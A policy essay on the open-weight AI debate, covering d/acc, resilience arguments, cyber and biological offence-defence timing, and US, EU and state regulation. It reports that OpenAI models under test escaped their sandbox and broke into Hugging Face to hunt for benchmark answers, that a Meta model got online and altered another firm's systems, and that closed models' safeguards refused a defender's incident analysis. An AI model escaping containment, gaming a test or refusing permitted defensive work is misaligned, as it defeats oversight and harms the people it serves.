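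The idea behind d/acc is about twenty years older than the name. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. He assumed that most technologies will eventually be developed, so people have more influence over the order in which they arrive than over which ones arrive.

Researchers at Oxford, led by Jonas Sandbrink, developed the idea in 2022. They distinguished technology that makes a dangerous invention safer, technology that limits the damage it does, and substitutes that do the same job with less risk, such as solar power in place of coal.

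Suppose that a dangerous ability will become available in 2028 and the defence against it in 2030, leaving people unprotected for two years. Finishing the defence a year early or delaying the danger by a year would each shorten that gap by a year. Bostrom wanted to do both. Buterin puts most of his effort into finishing defences early, because that requires no power over what other people build.

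He doesn't rule out delay, though. In the 2023 essay he wondered whether the public might prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI, combined with compulsory open source for everything below the limit. Jake Gold's 2026 proposal resembles the open-source requirement but doesn't include the ban.

*Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), a repost of his follow-up "d/acc: one year later", restates the general idea and then discusses limits on AI. Coinlive summarises two of these. One is legal liability for AI users, developers, and companies that offer AI as a service. The other is a global "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware, which Buterin would want if liability proved too weak. The pause would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. In one version, large AI machines would need weekly permission from three international bodies,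 and the permission would cover every machine or none, so nobody could use it to switch off a rival.

This measure is more drastic than anything in Amodei's proposals, so d/acc is not a case against all restriction. The measure would leave consumer hardware alone, which protects people's freedom to run their own models but also lets small dangerous models keep running. Liability would probably burden developers of open-weight models most, since they can't see or stop what users do.

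### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer defence, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They describe catastrophe caused by an AI with its own aims as speculative, and worry more about what people will do with AI.

Some supporters of open AI argue that developers can't prevent misuse through safeguards in the model itself, because whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A persuasive email could be for a marketing department or a fraudster. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work without that information, and companies already have them. The argument is convincing for email, but less so for requests with few innocent uses, such as how to make a known pathogen more contagious.

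Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, money for research on risks, and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. They contrast this with nonproliferation, by which they mean limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open weights. They have three main objections to it:

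1. Training keeps getting cheaper, so the rules would have to become ever more intrusive to have the same effect.
2. If most software relied on a few permitted models, a flaw in one of them would affect everyone at once.
3. A country that relies on keeping AI scarce may neglect its other defences, and will then be unprepared when the weights leak.

Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), uses fuzzers as a historical example. These programs automatically test software for flaws. They have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly a defensive tool because companies could run them on their own systems, which they could access more fully than attackers could. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions in computer security were painful. Fifteen-year-olds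 once took down major shopping sites, and schools, hospitals and power grids could be at similar risk now.

They think restriction can provide a delay of a few months at most, because open-weight models are only that far behind the leading models. But they accept that even a short delay could be useful, since tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. This puts them closer to Amodei than their criticism of nonproliferation suggests.

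The argument for relying on defensive technology is weakest on biology. Its proponents say that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as controls on dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. These defences may work as well against each attempt, but AI could increase the number of people capable of trying. A check that stops 99% of attempts will probably prevent every attack if there are five attempts, but not if there are a thousand.

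Resilience also requires governments to do many things well. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that legislatures have to fund the defences, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to act, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. They see this as a reason to improve ordinary government, but it is also a reason to doubt that the defences will be ready in time.

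They also concede that some of the policies they want, including open model releases, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one were built. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A LessWrong reply, *AI is not normal technology*, attributes the first essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the recommendations are bad, and most would be useful even if the forecast is wrong.

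### A software flaw and 28 days

The offence–defence balance describes whether a widely available technology helps attackers or defenders more. It differs by field because defenders have different jobs. A software company can search its own code for the flaws an attacker would look for, fix them once, and send the fix to millions of machines. A health ministry can't do the equivalent for a population and has to protect people one at a time.

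Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A new AI model can find a flaw in a widely used program. An attacker with the model needs 2 days to build an exploit, a working attack on the flaw. The program's developer writes a patch at once, but it takes 30 days to reach most machines. The period in which most machines are exposed is

exposure = patch time − exploit time − defenders' head start

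or zero if the result is negative. If everyone gets the model on the same day, this comes to 30 − 2 − 0 = 28 days. If defenders get it 60 days before attackers, the patch has reached most machines by day 30 and the exploit isn't ready until day 62, so the gap closes with a month to spare.

Small changes to the story can reopen it:

| Situation | Time to patch most machines | Exploit time | Head start | Exposure |
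|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model together | 30 days | 2 days | None | 28 days |
| Defenders get it early | 30 days | 2 days | 60 days | None |
| Defenders get it early but need 40 days to find the flaw | 70 days | 2 days | 60 days | 8 days |
| Defenders get it early but the machines are hospital equipment that is slow to update | 200 days | 2 days | 60 days | 138 days |

The calculation also assumes that attackers learn about the flaw only from the new model. But they can also learn about it by studying the patch as soon as the developer publishes it, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Once attackers have a model that can do this, defenders get much less protection from a head start on a better one, and the remedy is to install patches faster.

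### Amodei's objection from biology

The July 2026 industry letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei offers biology as a counterexample. He fears that a capable model could let someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with easily obtained materials, while the defence would take years even if all went well.

Covid-19 shows how long a defence can take to reach people. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies designed vaccines very quickly. In Britain, the first people outside trials received one that December, but half the world's population was not fully vaccinated until around the start of 2022. Having access 60 days earlier would have made little difference to a process that took about two years.

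Early access is also less useful in biology because a vaccine maker usually can't start until it knows which pathogen to target, whereas a software company can look for unknown flaws in its own program. AI might shorten the design stage, but that stage was already fast. Trials, manufacturing and reaching billions of people took most of the time.

The signatories could reply in two ways. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to get. They suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. Buterin's lamps and air filters would work against a pathogen nobody has identified, so people could install them in advance. Both replies give good reasons to think that defenders have some chance against biological attacks, and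 both support preparation, but neither shows that publishing a more capable model would help.

The tests that Amodei wants before release could only partly show whether a model helps attackers or defenders more. A laboratory can measure how much a model helps a novice, but it can't measure how quickly hospitals will install a patch or whether DNA suppliers check their customers. The same model could therefore be dangerous to release before those defences improve and fairly safe afterwards.

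### What the open model did at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 became the signatories' best example. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working exploit (Willison, 2026). The models escaped from a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's answers.

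*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were. According to Reuters, OpenAI's staff began to see signs that the models had escaped only after Hugging Face had gone public. Most of the models' roughly 17,600 actions failed, and they ran a destructive command on cloud services only as a simulation.

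Accounts differ on how open models helped. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says that its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, raised the alarm, but it doesn't say which model that was.

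After the intrusion, Hugging Face's security team used an open model to work out what the intruder had done. The team had first tried to have closed models read more than 17,000 recorded actions through the developers' services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Forlini identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran the open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. This kept the records, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company.

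This is evidence for part of the letter's claim, because the safeguards of closed models hindered a defender during an emergency and a downloaded model did not. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that an American company used a Chinese model to respond to an attack by American models. The ban on Chinese models that officials were considering that month could have removed this option.

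The incident doesn't support the broader claim that open release favours defenders. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the models behind the attack, so the defenders didn't need an equally capable model for this job. A closed model could also have done the job if the provider had approved Hugging Face in advance for security work, though the records would have gone to an outside company. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises other companies to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

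Nvidia drew a stronger conclusion. On 27 July, it and dozens of other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which will develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence. In the announcement, which Perrigo quotes, Nvidia said that defenders are constrained when they can't inspect advanced AI and run it on their own machines. This fairly describes Hugging Face's experience, but it doesn't address what attackers could do with the same models.

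The incident is also awkward for supporters of restriction. The attackers were closed models, and OpenAI says it never meant to release the ones involved in the break-in, so neither a ban on open weights nor a test before release would have stopped them. The test itself caused the harm, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system that pursued its instructions too literally would fail in testing, before anyone trusted it with important work.

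### Better attackers, proofs and early access

Attackers' tools have improved quickly since then. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy" that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over. The typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weaknesses, but it also had no active defenders. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models some extra access at the start.

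Other tests show the same trend, though less dramatically. The security firm Irregular tests how well models find flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges for GPT-6 Astra, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any of the hardest ones. In February, the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably finish had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate in November had been eight months.

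At that speed, even a short lead in time means a large gap in capability. If open models are four months behind, they can handle tasks only about 55% as long as the best closed models can, and if they are seven months behind, about 36% as long. But the lead is temporary, and on the same estimate of the lag, a downloadable model could match GPT-6 Astra's performance in the first half of 2027. AISI cautions, however, that its measurements of the lag don't predict whether open models will repeat the biggest recent jumps.

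These results measure attack without defence, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. A company with good monitoring might have noticed GPT-6.2 Astra early on, as Hugging Face eventually noticed its intruder. The simulation is fairly realistic for the many small organisations that have no one watching for intruders.

In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check each proof. In some cases, Claude first had to repair bugs it had found. Such work used to be so slow that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

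Proving that a program can't misuse its memory protects it more than patching a single flaw, because the proof rules out every flaw of that type, however clever the attacker becomes. After a patch, a better model may find the next flaw. A full proof of memory safety for OpenSSL would have ruled out the Heartbleed flaw, for example.

There are many proofs, but their scope is narrow. For one library, they show that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. They don't cover other kinds of program, stolen passwords or an employee who falls for a fraud, and they don't protect anyone still running the old version. Claude is also a closed model, and its developer could give everyone the benefit by publishing the proofs and repairs without the weights.

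Early access programmes follow a similar principle. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use its Mythos Preview model for defence while keeping it from the public. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The British government has been trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, as it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

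These programmes give defenders the head start described in the software example, but only the defenders the companies choose. Willison argues that unequal access to the best models hurts defenders, and Hugging Face's experience shows that this can happen even to a well-known technology company. Narayanan and Kapoor call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, since schools, hospitals and small businesses need help too. Most of these organisations couldn't do much with an advanced model, open or closed, and need someone to find the flaws and install the repairs for them.

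### When defenders need more time

Defence can replace restriction when the protection arrives before the attack, or soon enough afterwards to limit the damage. Browsers and large cloud services come close to meeting this condition. Their owners can test their code with the same models attackers use, send out updates automatically and restore lost data from backups. Keeping capable models from such defenders could easily do more harm than good, and the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face are a small example of this.

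Hospitals and power grids are harder to protect, because the repairs exist but take a long time to install. Restricting access for a few months helps if these organisations use the time to install them. If a government delays an open release by six months and no hospital updates its equipment, the same attacks will succeed six months later. A delay should therefore come with money and staff for the organisations furthest behind. Without that support, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a delay mostly postpones the damage.

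A few months is far too short a time to prepare for engineered pandemics. Screening DNA orders could be in place fairly soon, but improving the air in most buildings would take many years, and vaccines will be slow as long as trials and manufacturing are slow. Until these defenses are ready, Amodei has the stronger argument about biology, and there is a strong case for keeping the most dangerous biological abilities out of published models. Even Buterin's soft pause would last only a year or two, about as long as the world took to vaccinate half its people against Covid, even though those vaccines worked almost at the first attempt.

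## What the statements ask of governments, and what governments have done

Buterin's soft pause would need most of the world's governments to agree. Most counter-statements ask for much less, often mainly that governments hold back. Lawmakers have mostly done so on open weights. But the United States has lately become much stricter with closed American models, and some of its politicians want to restrict open Chinese ones.

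### Four kinds of request

The requests fall into four groups. Some signatories want governments not to license models or restrict weights early. Some want public money for computing power, data and testing. Some want to redirect regulation towards particular uses, proven harms or monopolies. A few want legal protection for people who build or study open models.

Besides the documents already described, the table includes *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), which sets out the requests of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies that sell software to other businesses.

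| Document | Refrain | Fund | Redirect | Protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's essay, 2023 | No regulatory barriers to open-source AI | Public use of AI for defence | Enforce existing criminal law | Nothing |
| Mozilla's statement and Senate evidence, 2023 | No restrictive licensing | Open research, privacy technology | Privacy and competition law, duties along the whole supply chain | Proportionate liability for open-source developers |
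| Letter to the Commerce Department, 2024 | No broad export controls on weights | Research into open approaches, better testing standards | Applications more than models | Nothing |
| Industry letter, 2026 | No "premature restrictions" | Computing power, datasets, evaluation tools | Demonstrated harms, unlawful copying of closed models | Legitimate distillation |
| Business Software Alliance, August 2026 | No exclusion of open models from federal purchasing | Shared tools for cyber defence | How a company uses a model, not how the developer released it | Nothing |

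### Where the requests conflict

Mozilla and Andreessen both oppose licensing, but they agree on little else about regulation. Mozilla's Surman told senators in 2023 that safeguards were needed "sooner rather than later" and that regulators should be well funded, shortly after Andreessen had listed risk management among his enemies. Mozilla and Andreessen's firm could both sign Microsoft's letter of July 2026 because it leaves out nearly everything they disagree about.

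Mozilla's documents differ on what to regulate. Surman was sceptical of regulating only applications, because some faults come from the original training and the model's developer is best placed to fix them. His example was a mental health company that adapts a large laboratory's model and finds that it gives harmful advice. Four months later, Mozilla summarised its joint letter to the Commerce Department as a call for policy to "focus more on AI applications, not models". The two positions can be reconciled, since "more" doesn't mean "only", and the letter was about whether to restrict the sharing of weights. But a legislator who read only the letter might write a law that doesn't cover the laboratory that trained the model.

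There is a similar disagreement about liability. Surman wants developers to share liability, with a lighter burden on non-profits than on large companies that release models as part of their business. Buterin would use liability to discourage dangerous AI. The software alliance wants responsibility to depend on conduct, so its members would probably accept liability for careless use but resist it for releasing a model.

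These differences make it hard to say whether the statements influenced governments. A law may match a request because officials read the letter, because they already had the same idea, or because someone else lobbied for it. A citation of a submission in an official report, or a legislator's account of who asked for an amendment, is much better evidence of influence.

### Europe's exemption and its limits

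The EU's AI Act is the most important law that treats open models differently. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) explains that open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation and information duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

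Publishing a model's weights isn't enough to qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or require companies with very large numbers of users to ask for permission. Llama models don't qualify because their licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

A model also loses the exemption if it poses what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

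A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of which models that covers:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the limit, because the model used all 405 billion of its weights for each of about 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V3 has more weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the limit. Yet V3, released only five months after Llama 3.1, did better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. The Commission can designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk, but only after identifying it.

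The guidelines deal quite well with small companies that adapt someone else's model. A company normally takes on the duties of a model developer only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. A bank with 50 custom versions of a large model would use far less than that.

LAION asked the European Parliament for an exemption in April 2023, but Parliament's draft that June still applied its duties for foundation models to open-source models. Pressure from governments was probably more effective. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had been lobbying for lighter rules, and the French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had signed Mozilla's statement a few weeks earlier. This shows that people who shared the signatories' views had power in the negotiations, but not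 that any letter changed the text.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 report

There is a stronger case that the statements influenced the government in Washington in 2024. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, had asked for comments on open weights under Biden's executive order. It received more than 300 and published its report on 30 July.

The NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify restricting open weights at the time, but also too weak to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to do three things:

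1. Collect evidence, through research, audits and tests of both open and closed models.
2. Compare the evidence with thresholds that would indicate a dangerous change.
3. Act if the risk justified it, possibly by restricting access to some models.

The agency judged open models by their marginal risk and cited work on the subject by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. The signatories of the March letter had relied on the same research, so they can fairly say that the argument reached officials, who used it. BSA, which had also sent comments, welcomed the report.

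The signatories got less than the headlines suggested. The NTIA accepted their standard for judging open models, but it also wanted the government to be ready to restrict some of them. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, so the government never built the monitoring system quite as the NTIA had described it. CAISI now does some of the testing.

### California's two bills and New York's law

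California's Senate Bill 1047 set off the first big legislative fight over these arguments. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

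Developers of open models feared the shutdown duty most, since they can't shut down a copy someone else has downloaded. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Responsibility for modified versions was harder to settle. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model became responsible for the result. If they spent less, the original developer still had to take reasonable care. Since a criminal can remove a model's refusals for a tiny fraction of $10 million, a careful lawyer might have advised Meta not to publish the weights of its largest models.

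Y Combinator and more than 100 start-up founders wrote against the bill in June 2024. Andreessen's firm, Meta, Google, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and eight Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it. OpenAI objected to the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the open research group EleutherAI sent a joint letter raising concerns about open source. Bengio, Hinton and Musk supported the bill.

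Anthropic's part in the bill's history is the best documented. It asked for changes in July, and Wiener adopted several of them and said so. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill in August.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection matches what many opponents had said about regulating uses, but the first is awkward for them because it would support a law that covers more models. Newsom didn't mention open weights in his message, so the veto is weak evidence that he accepted the case for them.

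The opponents had a clearer effect on what came next. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would advise him on new rules. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and whistleblower protection. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the work on marginal risk, was one of its lead writers. Wiener drew on the report for Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

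SB 53 leaves out the shutdown duty, the audits and the duty of reasonable care. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Meta could comply and still publish the weights of a dangerous model if it described the risks honestly. The law also sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which is close to what the 2026 signatories want from the federal government.

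New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have been hardest on open-weight developers. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it and brought the bill close to SB 53.

| | Developers covered | What they must do | Effect on open weights |
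|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown, audits, reasonable care | Responsibility for cheap modifications by others |
| SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish risk framework and model reports; report incidents in 15 days | No exemption and no limit on release |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety framework; report incidents in 72 hours | No exemption and no limit on release |

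New York therefore exempts small developers from its main duties but has no exemption for open models. A start-up that gives away a frontier model and earns little from it is exempt, while Meta is covered whether or not it publishes its weights. New York will probably learn less about open models from incident reports, because a developer can report only the incidents it hears about.

### From the Action Plan to the June order

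The Trump administration endorsed open models in July 2025. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the administration's plan of the same name as a roadmap for winning the "AI race". Under the plan's section on open models, developers decide whether to release their models openly, and the government should create a supportive environment for those that do. The plan proposes better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses that want to adopt open models.

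The signatories of the industry letter asked for much the same a year later, so they were partly asking the administration to keep to its own plan. Companies had a chance to influence the plan, because the White House had invited comments and received more than 10,000. But officials had their own reason to like open American models, which could become the standard that the rest of the world builds on, so it would be hard to separate that reason from any influence the companies had.

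By May 2026, officials were more worried about what the best models could do in a cyberattack. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The order he signed on 2 June is weaker. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30.

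The timing of the calls and the shorter period make this a fairly strong case of influence, though the account of the calls is second-hand. The order also rules out mandatory licensing, which nearly every counter-statement opposes. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that agencies are to develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and a voluntary way for companies to submit models, but that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing.

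The government soon acted as if it had a licensing power anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile agreed, under government pressure, to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted.

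The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only". A company could decline the review, but it would know what had happened to Anthropic. The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, outsiders still didn't know exactly which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

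Some people who want regulation also dislike this version. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that the system is arbitrary and may have more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic than with any danger from the models. Secret criteria are also bad for the companies that object to licensing, because developers can't prepare for them as they could for a published test.

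### Why the review leaves out open models

The framework's strangest feature is its exemption for open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett report this in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026), citing three unnamed people who knew the policy. Seger and colleagues had proposed nearly the opposite in 2023, because weights can't be recalled once they are published.

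In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a ban on open models but thinks this exemption goes too far. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees little sense in reviewing 1.1 but exempting 1.2 on the grounds that anyone will be able to download it.

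A possible argument for the exemption is that the review is meant for the strongest models, and open ones were still some months behind. Xinhua, citing people familiar with the plan, reported that an open model might still face review after a breakthrough in capability. This rule would be reasonable if someone regularly checked what open models could do. But according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer had found by September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

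MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and an association of small technology companies. The dates fit, because the industry letter came out eleven days before the White House showed companies the framework. But he infers the connection and cites no official who confirms it. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the calls in May.

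The framework couldn't have done much about Chinese models in any case, since it relies on developers cooperating. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models.

Congress might replace the framework with a law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophe. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state laws, possibly including those of California and New York.

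The senators hadn't published a text by mid-September, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November and that voters seem to want action on AI, but it isn't clear what form the action will take.

### Chinese models and the dispute over distillation

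American policy on Chinese open models has developed separately, and much of it concerns where the models came from. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats this as a trade complaint and argues that customers preferring a free model to an expensive one is "competition, not communism."

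On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". By then Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicising risks is much milder than the ban the companies had feared in July, and many of them want the promotion.

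The most detailed case against Chinese models is the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a joint report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November. It also examines whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, and concludes that no American open model competes at the price and performance customers want.

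The chairs questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The details in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) show how ordinary the use has become:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimates that replacing one of them could take six months.
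- Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything.

The chairs accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. They worry more about dependence. They compare the models to Huawei equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. They say some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

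The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. Huawei's customers needed new equipment and support from the company, while Airbnb can keep using its copy of Qwen for as long as it likes. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Airbnb would lose future versions, but the harm would be gradual and Airbnb would have time to switch. But a model with a hidden fault is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because companies rename models and build them into other products.

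*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the twelve recommendations. The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic tests of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The signatories of the industry letter could support the initiative, but the bar on federal contracts conflicts directly with the software alliance's request for neutral purchasing. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that on 2 December the alliance asked lawmakers to keep open-weight models available, citing lower costs across many industries. DoorDash was in an awkward position by then, because it had signed the industry letter and was also one of the chairs'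 main examples. Both chairs will lose their posts in January, when Democrats take the House, so their recommendations may matter less than whether the next chairs share their suspicion of China.

### What a restriction can reach after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. American export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can freely obtain, so a developer who puts a model's weights on the internet takes them outside those rules.

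The Biden administration wrote the first export controls on model weights in January 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models but stopped companies from sending the weights of other models above a compute threshold to countries such as China and Russia. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Harvard Law Review points out that this left the Commerce Department without an obvious legal category for Anthropic's models in June 2026, when the department treated access to a hosted service as an export.

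A government that wanted to restrict a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 would have several places to act:

- Before publication, it could restrict the sale of chips or block access to the American models that the developer distils.
- It could order American websites to stop offering the weights, which would mainly affect Hugging Face.
- It could forbid American cloud companies to run the model.
- It could forbid certain users to adopt the model, as the House chairs propose for federal contractors.

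None of this would remove copies that people already have or stop foreign websites from hosting the weights. MacCarthy replies that bans on guns and on images of child abuse are useful even though some people break them. His comparison works for ordinary companies, which would stop using a banned model at once. It is weaker for terrorists, because a single downloaded copy may be enough for an attack.

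Both sides tend to overlook how much a model's size affects whether its use can be controlled. Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most people who want to run it have to rent a server, and a rule for cloud companies would be a real obstacle for them. A small model that runs on a laptop is almost impossible to control after publication. An attacker could also use K3 abroad to train a small model for one task, then bring the small model home.

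A badly designed restriction could also help Chinese developers. One article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be easy to evade, and that it would be better to match each model's form of release to its risks. Another Just Security article warns that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, universities and governments elsewhere would build on Chinese models instead. This is a strong objection to restricting American releases alone, but not to testing them, unless the tests are so slow or expensive that developers give up.

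American developers might also challenge a restriction in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises legislators to build free-speech protections into any licensing system. Courts have usually wanted licensing systems for other kinds of speech to have clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. The August 2026 framework is secret, so it would do badly on clear criteria if the government ever made it compulsory for open models.

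### Safe harbours and mandatory tests

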